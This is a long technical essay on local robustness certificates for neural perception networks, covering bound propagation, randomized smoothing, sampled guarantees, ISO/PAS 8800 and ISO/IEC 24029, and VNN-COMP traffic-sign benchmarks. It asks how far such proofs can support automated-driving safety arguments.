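# Local robustness certificates for perception networks as evidence in automated driving safety arguments

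## What a robustness certificate says and how it is computed

The perception component of an automated vehicle is software that takes in camera images or lidar scans (lidar measures distance with laser pulses) and outputs a list of objects, such as cars and stop signs, with their locations. Neural networks do most of this processing. A local robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that, for one input to one such network, the output stays acceptable under every change in a stated set, such as all the ways of making each pixel slightly lighter or darker. Computer scientists have developed methods for producing these certificates since about 2017. A developer might offer them as evidence in a safety argument, which is a structured case that a vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use.

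The guarantees matter because small changes to an input can badly alter a network's output. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, reproduce a dashboard-camera image of a red traffic light that a network classified as green after a single pixel changed to green. They concede that the example is arguably artificial, but add that some modern cars have misread real signs, including one on which somebody had altered the digit 3. Researchers call inputs altered in this way adversarial examples. They can fool a network partly because each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If every input shifts slightly in the direction that increases the sum, the effects add up. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels holds about 150,000 values, so the total can be large even when no single shift is visible.

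Failing to find adversarial examples doesn't show that there are none. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes a small network that read a handwritten digit as an eight. The network still read the digit as an eight in the worst image found by an attack with 200 steps of gradient search and ten random restarts. An exhaustive search over the same set of changes then found an image that the network read as a two.

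### The guarantee as a formula

Write f for the network, x for the input, S(x) for the perturbation set (the changed inputs that the certificate covers) and P for the property that the output must have. The certificate is then the statement:

For all x′ in S(x), P(f(x′)) holds.

For a classifier, a network that gives each image one of several labels, P usually requires the correct label to keep the highest score. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, turn this into a minimisation problem. The margin is the correct label's score minus a rival label's score, and the problem is to find the smallest margin in S(x). If that minimum is above zero for every rival, no change allowed by S(x) can flip the label.

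Most published certificates use a norm ball for S(x), the set of all inputs within a distance ε of x, where ε is called the perturbation budget. Under the ℓ∞ norm, distance means the largest change to any single value, so the ball is a box in which all values may change at once, each by up to ε and independently of the others. Each value in an image is commonly a level from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to between 0 and 1. A budget of ε = 8/255 therefore lets each value change by up to eight levels.

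The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared changes, so an ℓ2 radius limits the changes to all the values jointly. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that a radius of 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 levels, ten pixels by 80, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8. Spread evenly over all the values of a 224 × 224 colour image, the same radius allows a change of about two thirds of a level in each. An ℓ2 ball of radius 1.0 therefore doesn't contain the ℓ∞ ball with a radius of one level, and the two kinds of radius can't be compared number for number.

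A verifier is a program that tries to prove the formula. A sound verifier never reports a property as proved when it is false. A complete verifier, given enough time, either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. Li and colleagues note that complete verification is NP-complete, and every complete method they survey takes exponential time in the worst case.

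Researchers usually summarize a test set by its certified accuracy, the share of inputs on which the network is both correct and certified at a given budget. With a deterministic verifier, this figure is a lower bound on the share on which the network is correct and robust. Gowal and colleagues, for example, gave an exact solver ten minutes per image and, if it ran out of time, tried a method that needs less computation. If both failed, they counted the image as attackable, although it may well have been robust. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) adds an upper bound, the share of test inputs on which an attack found no counterexample. A wide gap between the two bounds can come from a weak verifier or a weak attack as easily as from the network itself.

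### Bounds, layer by layer

Bound propagation computes, layer by layer, limits on the values a network can take over the perturbation set. Kwiatkowska and Zhang explain it on a toy network whose first two neurons are enough to show both the idea and the trouble with it:

a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Let a be the score for the correct label and b the score for the only other label, so the margin is a − b. At the input x = (0.6, 0.2), the scores are 0.8 and 0.4, so the margin is 0.4. Suppose each component of x can change by up to ε = 0.15.

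Interval bound propagation, the simplest method, computes a lower and an upper bound on every neuron's value. Gowal and colleagues represent each interval by a midpoint μ and a radius r. A linear layer with weights W turns the midpoint into Wμ plus a constant and the radius into |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. The method then applies ReLU to both ends of the interval. Here x₁ lies in [0.45, 0.75] and x₂ in [0.05, 0.35]. Both neurons have a radius of 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.3, which puts a in [0.5, 1.1] and b in [0.1, 0.7]. The lower bound on the margin is therefore 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, which is negative and so neither proves nor disproves robustness.

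The point is in fact robust. Both ReLUs receive positive inputs throughout the box, so the margin is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, and since x₂ is at least 0.05, the true minimum is 0.1. The interval bounds were too loose to show this because they combined the lowest a, which requires x₁ = 0.45, with the highest b, which requires x₁ = 0.75, and no input has both values at once. In a real network, every layer loosens the bounds in the same way. The method is fast, taking about as much computation as running the network twice, but Li and colleagues report that its bounds are too loose to be of any use on large models for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

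Linear bound propagation avoids much of the slack by tracking formulas instead of the numbers used in the interval method. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced a widely used version called CROWN. It encloses each neuron between two linear functions and substitutes them backwards from the output until only a linear function of the input remains. The minimum of that function over an ℓ∞ ball is its value at the centre minus ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients. For the margin 2x₂, this gives 0.4 − 0.15 × 2 = 0.1, which is the exact answer. Zhang and colleagues could compute a bound for a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

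The toy example is an easy case because neither ReLU switches between zero and positive inside the box. If the input moves to (0.2, 0.2) and ε stays at 0.15, the margin at the centre is still 0.4, but x₁ − x₂ now ranges from −0.3 to 0.3, so b's ReLU can switch. Verifiers call such a neuron unstable. A single straight line cannot match the ReLU over this range, so the method uses a line that lies on or above it, b ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.15. The margin is then at least 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.15, which falls to −0.05 at one corner of the box. Plain intervals would give −0.2, and the true minimum is again 0.1. The linear bound is much tighter than the interval bound, but it is still negative, so it does not prove the property.

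### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose, a verifier can split the problem into pieces and bound each piece separately. It keeps splitting the undecided pieces until it has proved every piece safe or found a counterexample. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and Turkaslan, 2019) showed that several earlier verifiers were special cases of this scheme. At (0.2, 0.2), one split at x₁ = x₂ is enough to prove the whole box safe. Where x₁ − x₂ is zero or more, the margin is 2x₂, which is at least 0.1. Where x₁ − x₂ is negative, b is zero and the margin is x₁ + x₂, which is also at least 0.1.

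A verifier can also split the input range, and how much this improves the bound depends on which input it splits. At (0.6, 0.2), plain intervals gave a bound of −0.2. Splitting the range of x₁ in half raises the bound to −0.05, and splitting it into quarters raises it to 0.025, which is positive and so proves robustness. Splitting the range of x₂ doesn't help, however fine the slices, because the slice with the smallest x₂ always keeps the bound of −0.2. With two inputs, it is easy to see which to split, but a network has thousands of candidates. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes an exponentially growing search tree that verifiers limit with heuristics.

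Speed was the obstacle for some years because verifiers handed each piece to a slow linear-programming solver. Fast linear bounds could not use the information in a cut (that x₁ − x₂ is positive in this piece, say). *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and Xu, 2021) encoded the cuts in the bounds through adjustable multipliers, and its verifier ran up to a thousand times faster than the solver-based ones. The pieces can also run in parallel on a graphics processor, as *Closing the Loop* (2026) notes. The same combination of linear bounds with branch and bound underlies α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition in 2026, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

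Network size still limits complete verification. Li and colleagues estimate that the tools that won in 2021 and 2022 could handle up to about 100,000 neurons in networks trained specifically to be easy to certify, and about 10,000 neurons in roughly six layers in other networks.

A proof of this kind also normally treats the network as a mathematical function on real numbers, whereas the computer in a car rounds. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision, and even the order of a sum can change its result. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used this to build networks that detect the precision or order of operations on the machine they run on and change their output accordingly. All the verifiers they tested wrongly certified such networks. A carmaker has no reason to build a network like this, and in an ordinary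 network rounding probably matters only where the certified margin is close to zero. A strict proof about the deployed network must still account for the arithmetic of the computer it runs on.

### Guarantees that rest on random samples

Randomized smoothing gets around the size limit by ignoring the inside of the network. The method replaces the network by its aggregate output on noisy copies of the input, and the guarantee it yields holds for the replacement. In the version of Cohen and colleagues, one adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the image, has the original classifier f label the result, repeats this many times and takes the most frequent label. That procedure defines a new classifier, g. If f gives the winning label with probability p and the runner-up with probability q, then the answer of g cannot change within the ℓ2 radius

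R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the radius is 0.64.

Moving the image moves its cloud of noisy copies, and the proof uses the overlap between the old cloud and the new one. Cohen and colleagues consider all classifiers that give the winning label with probability p and find the one that loses the most votes for that label when the cloud moves by a distance d. With two labels, this classifier's boundary is a flat plane perpendicular to the movement, and the winning label's vote share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). The certified radius is the distance at which that share reaches one half. Because this is the worst case over all classifiers, the certificate holds for an f of any architecture or size.

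Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the certificate relies on sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for p, and the procedure abstained if that limit was not above one half. At their confidence level of 99.9%, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a false certificate. On 500 ImageNet images, their certified accuracy was 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1.0 and 12% at radius 3.0. The smoothed classifiers used for these three results were right on 67%, 57% and 44% of unperturbed images, respectively.

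Each certificate took 110 seconds. That might be acceptable in a laboratory, but a vehicle that wants the benefit of the guarantee has to run g on the road, because a certificate for g promises nothing about f. With 100 noisy copies per image, a prediction took 0.15 seconds on the hardware of 2019, and the classifier abstained on 12% of images. Newer chips shorten the time. They don't change the fact that every frame needs a hundred passes through the network where one used to do. (Smoothing the position of a box takes further machinery, since coordinates cannot be put to a vote.)

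A sampled guarantee limits, with a given confidence, the share of randomly drawn perturbations that cause failure. It is also called a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. The simplest method is to draw perturbations independently, run the network on each and count the failures. If about 4,600 draws produce no failures, the failure share is below 0.1% with 99% confidence. This method works for networks of any size and requires no changes to them.

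In the toy network, a guarantee that tolerates 5% failures can hold at a point that is not robust. When ε is raised to 0.21 at x = (0.6, 0.2), the second input can drop to −0.01. The margin is negative whenever x₂ is negative, so the point is no longer robust. If the perturbations are spread evenly over the box, only 2.4% of them cause the failure, so the guarantee would hold. If the disturbance only lowers x₂, as a loss of light might lower every pixel, the failure share doubles to 4.8% with the same network, input and ε.

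Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, argues that the probability of failure is often more useful to know than the worst case. Worst-case analysis suits security, where an attacker searches for a single bad input, but in a benign setting it is enough to keep the risk below an acceptable threshold. That seems right, but the value of the probability then depends on how closely the chosen distribution matches the effects of real weather, lenses and sensors. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a deliberately conservative estimate for cases where the distribution is unknown.

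Authors apply the word "certified" to all of these results, although they support different claims:

| Result | What it is about | Perturbations covered | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic proof | The network itself, in the arithmetic that the verifier models | Every one in the set | None, if the verifier is sound |
| Smoothing certificate | The smoothed replacement | Every one within the ℓ2 radius | A small chance that the certificate is false |
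| Sampled guarantee | The network itself | Random draws from a chosen distribution | A tolerated share of failures, and a small chance that the true share is higher |

The smoothing certificate is the easiest to misclassify because it uses random noise. As Zhao points out, the noise is only the means of finding a radius within which no adversarial example exists.

### From labels to boxes

A driving system must locate objects as well as classify them, so a certificate for a detector requires a property P about boxes. Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well a detected box matches the true one by dividing the area where they overlap by the total area they cover. Two boxes of 100 × 100 pixels, one shifted sideways by 20 pixels, have an IoU of 8,000 / 12,000, or about 0.67. A detector's network typically proposes several overlapping boxes for the same car, and a later step called non-maximum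 suppression (NMS) keeps the highest-scoring box and discards its overlapping duplicates. A small change in scores can alter which box NMS keeps, so a proof about the network's raw output doesn't automatically hold for the final list of objects.

### What "local" leaves out

Every guarantee described so far concerns one input and its neighbourhood. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) examines how much such neighbourhoods cover on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. Certified neighbourhoods of the training images could verify 0% of the test images, because the test images lay too far away. In the paper's example, a training image has an adversarial example at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.2, so any certified ball around it must have a smaller radius than that, but a test image whose closest training image is this one lies more than 0.2 away.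 The paper proposes defining a region by which neurons are active instead of by distance in pixels, and such regions covered up to 84% of the test images. With norm balls, certificates for a thousand road images cover a thousand small regions, and the next frame from the camera will almost certainly lie outside all of them.

A certificate also doesn't check whether the label is correct. In a proof of correct classification, the "correct" answer in P is the one the annotator assigned, and annotators make mistakes. For example, Geng and colleagues show an MNIST test image labeled 7 that their verified pattern identifies as a 1. Some certificates don't use a label and require only that the output stay the same as for the unperturbed image. A network that classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign can satisfy that requirement at a large ε and be wrong on every input in the set.

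## Where a certificate fits in a driving safety argument

A safety argument starts from a claim about the whole vehicle, such as that it almost never runs a stop sign. The developer breaks this claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. A local robustness certificate supports one of the narrowest claims, since it covers only one network's behaviour on inputs close to a given input. Its value as evidence depends on the steps that connect this narrow claim to the claim about the vehicle.

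ISO/PAS 8800, a specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2024), covers safety arguments for AI in production road vehicles. It doesn't detail particular methods such as deep neural networks, and ISO has already marked it for revision. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by the British Standards Institution (BSI), works through the specification for a detector that finds traffic signs in camera images. The example runs from a hazard on the road to a piece of verification evidence.

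### From a missed stop sign to a haze curve

The hazard is that the vehicle fails to stop at a stop sign. A safety analysis first sets how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable. Engineers then turn that number into requirements on the detector by considering how many signs the vehicle will meet, how many frames will show each one and how much distance the vehicle needs to brake. Hawkins arrives at three requirements:

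- The detector must find a stop sign on the vehicle's path in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it must report none in more than 99% of frames, because needless braking invites rear-end collisions.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Developers usually score detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which combines how many objects the detector finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well its boxes overlap the true ones. Hawkins expresses all three requirements as a single threshold, an mAP of at least 0.90 for stop signs, and notes that the developer must still justify doing so. That could be difficult, because a detector can have a high average and still fail in the cases that matter. For example, a detector that misses the same faded stop sign in every frame loses little mAP, even though the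 vehicle drives past that sign without stopping.

A robustness requirement extends the threshold to six kinds of variation: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, partial obstruction of the sign and damage to it. Each has three or four levels, which gives 1,728 combinations, and the developer must obtain images of every viable one. The example uses about 52,000 images from German roads, with synthetic fog, glare and rain added to cover missing combinations. The detector is a YOLO ("you only look once") network, a common type that finds all the objects in an image in a single pass.

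Fog receives special attention in verification because it is hard for the vehicle's sensor. The aim is to show that the detector spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. Hawkins uses DeepCert, a method he describes as providing "test and formal verification evidence". The result is a graph of mAP against the strength of the haze added to the images. It shows that the chosen network keeps the required mAP of 0.90 up to a haze strength of 0.5.

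It is unclear whether this graph formally proves anything. An mAP comes from running a detector on a set of images, so a curve of mAP values is a test result, though a reader of the finished argument could easily mistake it for a proof. A proof would need a stated property of the bounding boxes, but the DeepCert paper that Hawkins cites is, judging by its title, about image classifiers. He gives no number of certified images, and he does not connect a haze strength of 0.5 to the fog levels in the requirement (low, medium and high) or to the performance of a human driver. The example illustrates a process, and Hawkins expects a real project to repeat the steps, perhaps ending with a vehicle that may operate only up to a certain level of fog.

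A real certificate could rule out a dip below 95% between tested haze strengths, which the curve can't. Let S(x) contain a frame x under every haze strength from 0 to 0.5, and let P require a stop-sign box close enough to the true one. If a verifier certifies at least 95% of the frames that show a nearby stop sign, the detector meets the 95% requirement on those frames at every strength in the range, even if the strength differs from frame to frame.

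### From single frames to crashes

Hawkins's example contains no figures that link the 95% requirement to a crash rate. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for making that link. It cites an earlier template for safety arguments. One sample claim in the template is that a vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, and another is that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images containing them. The template does not show how the detection rate affects the crash rate.

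Their linking argument connects the two levels with probabilities. For each hazardous scenario, it limits the rate of crashes caused by misperception to a product of three factors:

crash rate ≤ (how often the scenario occurs) × (chance of a dangerous run of misperceptions in it) × (chance that such a run ends in a crash)

The middle factor depends on the perception component. The method splits this factor by conditions that make perception harder, such as rain or crowding, and reduces each part to single-frame error rates. Separate claims cover hazards and dangerous runs of errors that the analysis missed.

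Salay and colleagues tried this on PointPillars, a lidar detector, in a vehicle that approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h and processes ten frames per second. Using physics and simulation, they found that interrupting braking for 0.48 seconds, or five frames, could cause a collision. The vehicle's tracker, which links detections over time, drops a car only after nine consecutive misses, so a collision would require at least 14 misses. The longest approach lasts 55 frames.

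The test data came from KITTI, a public dataset of driving in and around Karlsruhe in clear summer daylight:

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Share in which the detector missed the car ahead | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit on that share (99% confidence) | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Resulting chance of 14 or more misses in 55 frames | 0.001% | 0.2% |

When the two kinds of scene are weighted by how common they are, the upper bound on the chance of a dangerous run is about one in 10,000 approaches. The case study assumes one approach every 500 metres and counts every dangerous run as a crash, so the bound allows one crash about every 5,000 kilometres. That rate is far too high for a real vehicle, although both assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. Crowded scenes account for almost 90% of the total, even though the detector missed a slightly smaller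 share of cars in them, because the sample of 67 frames was too small to support a low limit.

The calculation also makes the optimistic assumption that misses in successive frames are independent. Salay and colleagues concede that this is wrong for unusual cars, which the detector will probably miss repeatedly. In the extreme case, where the detector misses a given car either in every frame or in none, the chance of a dangerous run of misses in ordinary scenes is as high as 6.7%, nearly 6,000 times the figure in the table.

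Certificates could enter at the bottom of this argument, in the claims about single frames. If P requires the detector to find the car ahead, a certificate for one frame rules out a miss for every scan in S(x). The share of frames without a certificate is then an upper limit, on that sample, for the share in which some change in the set causes a miss. A developer could also use clear-weather frames as evidence about a harder condition, provided that S(x) contains the effects of that condition. This might work for haze, but not for crowding, because no small change to a scan adds ten cars to the scene. Certificates also don't repair the independence assumption, since they give no information about whether a detector that misses a car once will miss it again. (Perception contracts, the subject of a later section, avoid these probabilities by bounding perception error tightly enough to prove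 the control loop safe.)

### What the robustness standards require

ISO/IEC (2023), a joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, published the international standard on formal methods for neural network robustness, ISO/IEC 24029-2. It applies to neural networks in any field. A developer must first define a domain, which is a set of possible inputs described by clear attributes, and can then try to prove four kinds of property:

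| Property | What a proof establishes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | The output stays the same throughout the domain | A car keeps its label when the image rotates by up to 5 degrees |
| Sensitivity | The output varies by no more than a set threshold | The edge of a detected box moves by at most three pixels |
| Relevance | The inputs influence the output in the expected order | The pixels showing the wheels matter most for identifying a vehicle |
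| Reachability | The system, acting in its environment, reaches or avoids certain states | An aircraft with a collision-avoidance network never reaches a collision state |

Most robustness certificates for perception establish stability or sensitivity. A reachability proof is closer to what a safety argument needs, but it also requires a model of the environment.

Local certificates are an awkward fit for the standard. A stability criterion must hold "within a specific domain, not just for a specific set of examples", yet ISO/IEC also note that a local guarantee does not extend to other samples. A developer could meet the wording by declaring the neighbourhood S(x) to be the domain, but the proof would then cover only that neighbourhood. The standard's example of a property that holds for all inputs is from an aircraft collision-avoidance network. Its inputs have a physical meaning, such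 as distance and speed, and engineers can write down the valid range of each. This doesn't work for cameras, because nobody can specify pixel ranges that define a British road in the rain.

In a rationale for the standard, BSI advises engineers to ask which property they want and how to translate it into terms that formal methods can prove. The standard's clause on robustness properties leaves that choice to them and doesn't set a minimum number of inputs or a size for the perturbation set.

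Part 3 of the series, on statistical methods, was still a draft when voting on it closed on 28 April 2026. The draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) describes methods that estimate the probability of a robustness failure by sampling. They can explore the whole input space, but they are not sound. The developer must set the tolerated probability of failure before the assessment and test perturbations both separately and in meaningful combinations.

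### Five inferences from a certificate to a safety claim

Suppose that a verifier has certified 50 frames showing stop signs against haze, and that a developer wants to use this as evidence that the vehicle will stop in fog. The developer has to defend five inferences:

1. The perturbation set represents real variation. Fog hides distant objects more than near ones and scatters the light of headlamps. A uniform white veil over the image does neither, so a proof about the veil may not hold for fog.
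2. The property matters for driving. A proof that the label stays "stop sign" leaves open where the detector places the sign. Even a proof about the box concerns a single frame, and the vehicle acts on many.
3. The certified images represent the operating domain. In Hawkins's example, the images come from German roads and from a different camera than the one on the vehicle, which must recognize British signs. He reports that the developers removed irrelevant signs and that the two cameras are comparable.
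4. The verified network is the deployed one. Engineers may change a network's arithmetic to suit the chip in the vehicle, and ISO/IEC recommend testing whether such a change has reduced robustness. Software around the network matters too. Hawkins's system adjusts light levels, removes noise and resizes each image before the network receives it, so a limit on changes at the network's input is not a limit on changes at the camera.
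5. The verifier is correct. Verifiers are programs and have bugs, some of which the next section describes.

The claim about fog needs all five. If an assessor were 90% confident in each and the doubts were independent, the combined confidence would be 59%. Better verification algorithms would have a limited effect, because most of the doubts concern the camera, the road and the vehicle's software.

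### How many images are enough?

The third inference, from the certified images to the operating domain, has a statistical part that one can calculate. Assume that the developer draws images at random from the conditions in which the vehicle will drive, and let p be the share of all such images that the verifier could certify. The chance that n images in a row are certifiable is pⁿ. The 95% lower confidence limit is the value of p for which that chance is 5%:

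p = 0.05^(1/n)

For 50 certified images out of 50, the limit is about 94.2%, so the result is compatible with up to 5.8% of images being uncertifiable. (Salay and colleagues use a normal approximation for their limits. Its margin of error shrinks to zero when a sample contains no failures, so it would turn the same 50 successes into a share of 100%.)

To show with the same confidence that fewer than one image in a million is uncertifiable, the developer would need

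n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.000001) ≈ 3.0 million

images, all of them certified. A single exception would raise the number to about 4.7 million. At 110 seconds per image, the time that Cohen and colleagues needed for a smoothing certificate, three million images would occupy one machine for about ten years. Many machines could share the work, however, and two other obstacles are more serious. A camera that takes ten frames per second records three million in 83 hours, but neighbouring frames show almost the same scene and are not independent draws. The network must also be certifiable almost everywhere. For an even chance of passing, the true share of uncertifiable images would have to be about one in four million, whereas the smoothed ImageNet classifier of Cohen and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5.

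Ordinary testing needs just as many images. If a network classifies 50 of 50 random images correctly, the same formula gives a lower limit of 94.2% on its accuracy. A certificate extends the result for each image from one input to a set of inputs. This is a real gain, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty in the formula, which comes from the choice of scenes.

Whether a developer needs a rate of one in a million depends on what counts as a failure. Hawkins's detector is allowed to miss a stop sign in 5% of frames. If the developer drew 59 frames independently and all of them were certified, that would be enough to support the requirement, provided the other inferences held. A requirement this loose makes sense only if the misses are scattered, so that the vehicle sees the sign in other frames. If a detector misses the same sign throughout the approach, the developer has to count missed signs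 instead of missed frames, and the tolerable rate is much lower.

### Combining certificates with an operational profile

*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to turn certificates into a reliability estimate. It starts from the operational profile, which gives the probability that each possible input will occur in use. The probability of failure is the total probability of all the inputs that the network gets wrong.

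Certified regions limit this number. If the network is right everywhere inside them, it can fail only on inputs outside, so the failure probability is at most u, the share of the operational profile that the regions leave uncovered. This holds only if the verifier is correct and every input in a region has the same true label as the input at its centre. An assessor who is not sure of these assumptions assigns them a confidence θ, which yields the statement:

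Pr(failure probability ≤ u) = θ

Conservative Bayesian inference then updates the statement with experience on the road. It requires only this partial statement and assumes the least favourable prior distribution compatible with it, whereas ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a full prior, in which the assessor states how likely every possible failure probability is.

Suppose that the certified regions cover 99.99% of the operational profile, that θ is 90% and that the vehicle needs a failure probability below one in 1,000. The least favourable distribution puts 90% of its weight at one in 10,000 and the other 10% just above one in 1,000. After about 2,700 uses without a failure, the assessor can be 99% confident that the network meets the requirement. A conventional test without the certificates would need about 4,600 failure-free uses.

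That saving depends on 99.99% coverage, and norm balls around images cover far less. In the MNIST experiment of Geng and colleagues, the balls covered none of the test images. If the uncovered share u is larger than the vehicle's permitted failure probability, the least favourable distribution gives no weight to networks that meet the requirement. No amount of failure-free driving can change that, so the assessor has to find prior confidence elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the coverage argument with inputs distributed evenly along a line, where a few intervals can cover most of the space.

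The Bayesian step also assumes that uses of the network are independent and that neither the network nor the operational profile changes. Zhao and colleagues list these assumptions as open challenges. They expect dependence to matter little when failures are rare, but call for further study. For a camera, dependence seems a serious problem, since consecutive frames are nearly identical and a detector can miss an unusual car throughout the approach. The profile could just as easily change, for example if the vehicle enters service in a new city or when winter comes. The value of θ rests partly on expert judgement, and how to derive it rigorously is also an open question.

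Mu and Lim (2025) argue in *Get Global Guarantees* that the gap between certified accuracy and the upper bound from attacks is often too wide to be informative. They instead use a hypothesis test to estimate the probability of failure under perturbation over the data distribution. This removes the need to cover the input space with certified regions, but it gives up the guarantee for every perturbation in a set. A developer would also still have to draw the images from the conditions in which the vehicle will drive.

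## Traffic-sign classifiers: small proofs and the reliability of the verifier

Classifying the sign in a cropped image is one of the simplest perception tasks in driving, so it is a good first test of what verifiers can prove. The public results come from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held annually since 2020. For each query, the organizers give every tool the same network, perturbation set, property and time limit, on cloud machines of equal cost. The tool can report that the property holds, produce a counterexample or return no verdict.

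### Forty-five queries about nine signs

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes three sign classifiers that Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan of the West University of Timişoara trained on German signs in 43 classes. The networks are binarized, so most of their weights and internal signals can only be −1 or +1. This saves memory and power, which are scarce in a vehicle.

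| Input image (pixels) | Parameters | Accuracy, German signs | Belgian signs | Chinese signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 1.78 million | 96.5% | 88.2% | 81.5% |
| 48 × 48 | 0.91 million | 95.3% | 87.8% | 83.9% |
| 30 × 30 | 1.01 million | 81.5% | not reported | not reported |

For each of the three networks, Eraşcu and Postovan drew three German test images at random and set five ℓ∞ budgets, ε = 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, which gives 45 queries in total. The budgets are presumably pixel levels on a 0–255 scale, since on a 0–1 scale even the smallest would allow every possible image. Each query has a time limit of 480 seconds.

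When the organizers ran these 45 queries in July 2026, no tool proved any of them. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN refuted 36, a tool called Vibecheck refuted 22, and PyRAT refuted 1, and that each left the rest open. None of the other ten tools in the competition solved any.

A counterexample at one budget is also a counterexample at every larger one, so the totals reveal something about the individual signs. An image with no counterexample at ε = 5 has none at 1 or 3 either, and therefore accounts for at least three of the queries that α,β-CROWN left open. There were nine of those, so at most three images can be of this kind. For at least six of the nine signs, then, changing each pixel value by no more than 2% of its range is enough to produce a wrong label. (Some of the nine may be wrong without any change. The benchmark's description doesn't exclude misclassified images,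 and the smallest network gets almost one in five wrong.)

The lack of proofs is thus mostly due to the networks, since a sound verifier cannot prove a false property. The nine open queries could be true or false, and binarization makes them hard to settle. A binarized neuron outputs −1 if its input is negative and +1 otherwise. If bound propagation can only place the input between −0.1 and 0.1, the best linear bounds still allow every output from −1 to 1 when the input is zero, and narrowing the range around zero doesn't help. For a ReLU with the same input range, the gap at zero is only 0.05, and it shrinks with the range. Network size matters less here than one might expect. On VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 queries, although some of them changed only a single pixel.

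### What a proof about a cropped sign would omit

If a tool proved the 64 × 64 network robust on one image at ε = 1, the network would give the same label after any change of up to one level in each of the 12,288 pixel values. But the sign in that image has already been found and cropped. In a vehicle, a detector does this, and shifting the crop two pixels to the left changes the values along edges in the image by far more than one level. The proof would not cover the shifted crop or a sign that the detector missed.

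The proof would also be limited to German signs. The error rate of the 64 × 64 network rises from 3.6% to 18.5% on Chinese signs, and even that understates the problem because Eraşcu and Postovan removed every sign type without a German counterpart, which eliminated 43 of the 58 Chinese classes and 39 of the 62 Belgian ones. A vehicle in China or Belgium would still encounter these signs, and the network would give each one a German label. A verifier that checks only whether the label stays the same could certify that wrong label.

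The benchmark also uses only three images per network. Even if a tool had certified all three, the formula from the previous section would give a lower limit of just 0.05^(1/3), or 37%, on the share of certifiable images. The benchmark exists to compare verifiers, and a developer couldn't use it as evidence about a sign classifier.

### CCTSDB: a detector with two inputs

Verifiers do much better on CCTSDB, a benchmark of 39 queries named after a Chinese dataset for sign detection. Its two networks have about 100,000 parameters each, and in 2026 four tools solved every query, with 11 proofs and 28 refutations each. (The competition also includes a small YOLO detector, which the next section covers, and MetaRoom, on indoor camera motion, which comes up later.)

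The main reason is probably that only two numbers determine everything that can vary in the image. A verifier can cut each number's range into 100 slices and bound the network's output on all 10,000 resulting rectangles. For the smallest sign classifier, even halving the range of each of its 2,700 pixel values would produce 2²⁷⁰⁰ pieces.

The drawback is that two parameters describe only a surface in the space of images, a much thinner set than a norm ball, and the proof covers nothing off that surface. This limit can be reasonable to accept if the parameters describe something that happens on the road. However, neither competition report explains what the two parameters in CCTSDB control, so it is hard to say how useful the 11 proofs are to a developer of automated driving systems.

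### "Verified" doesn't always mean proved

The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and none for giving up, and it deducts 150 for a wrong one. If p is the chance that an answer is correct, giving it pays on average when

10p > 150(1 − p),

that is, when p exceeds 93.75%. The penalty deters wild guessing, but a tool can still gain points from claims that would be far too uncertain for a safety argument.

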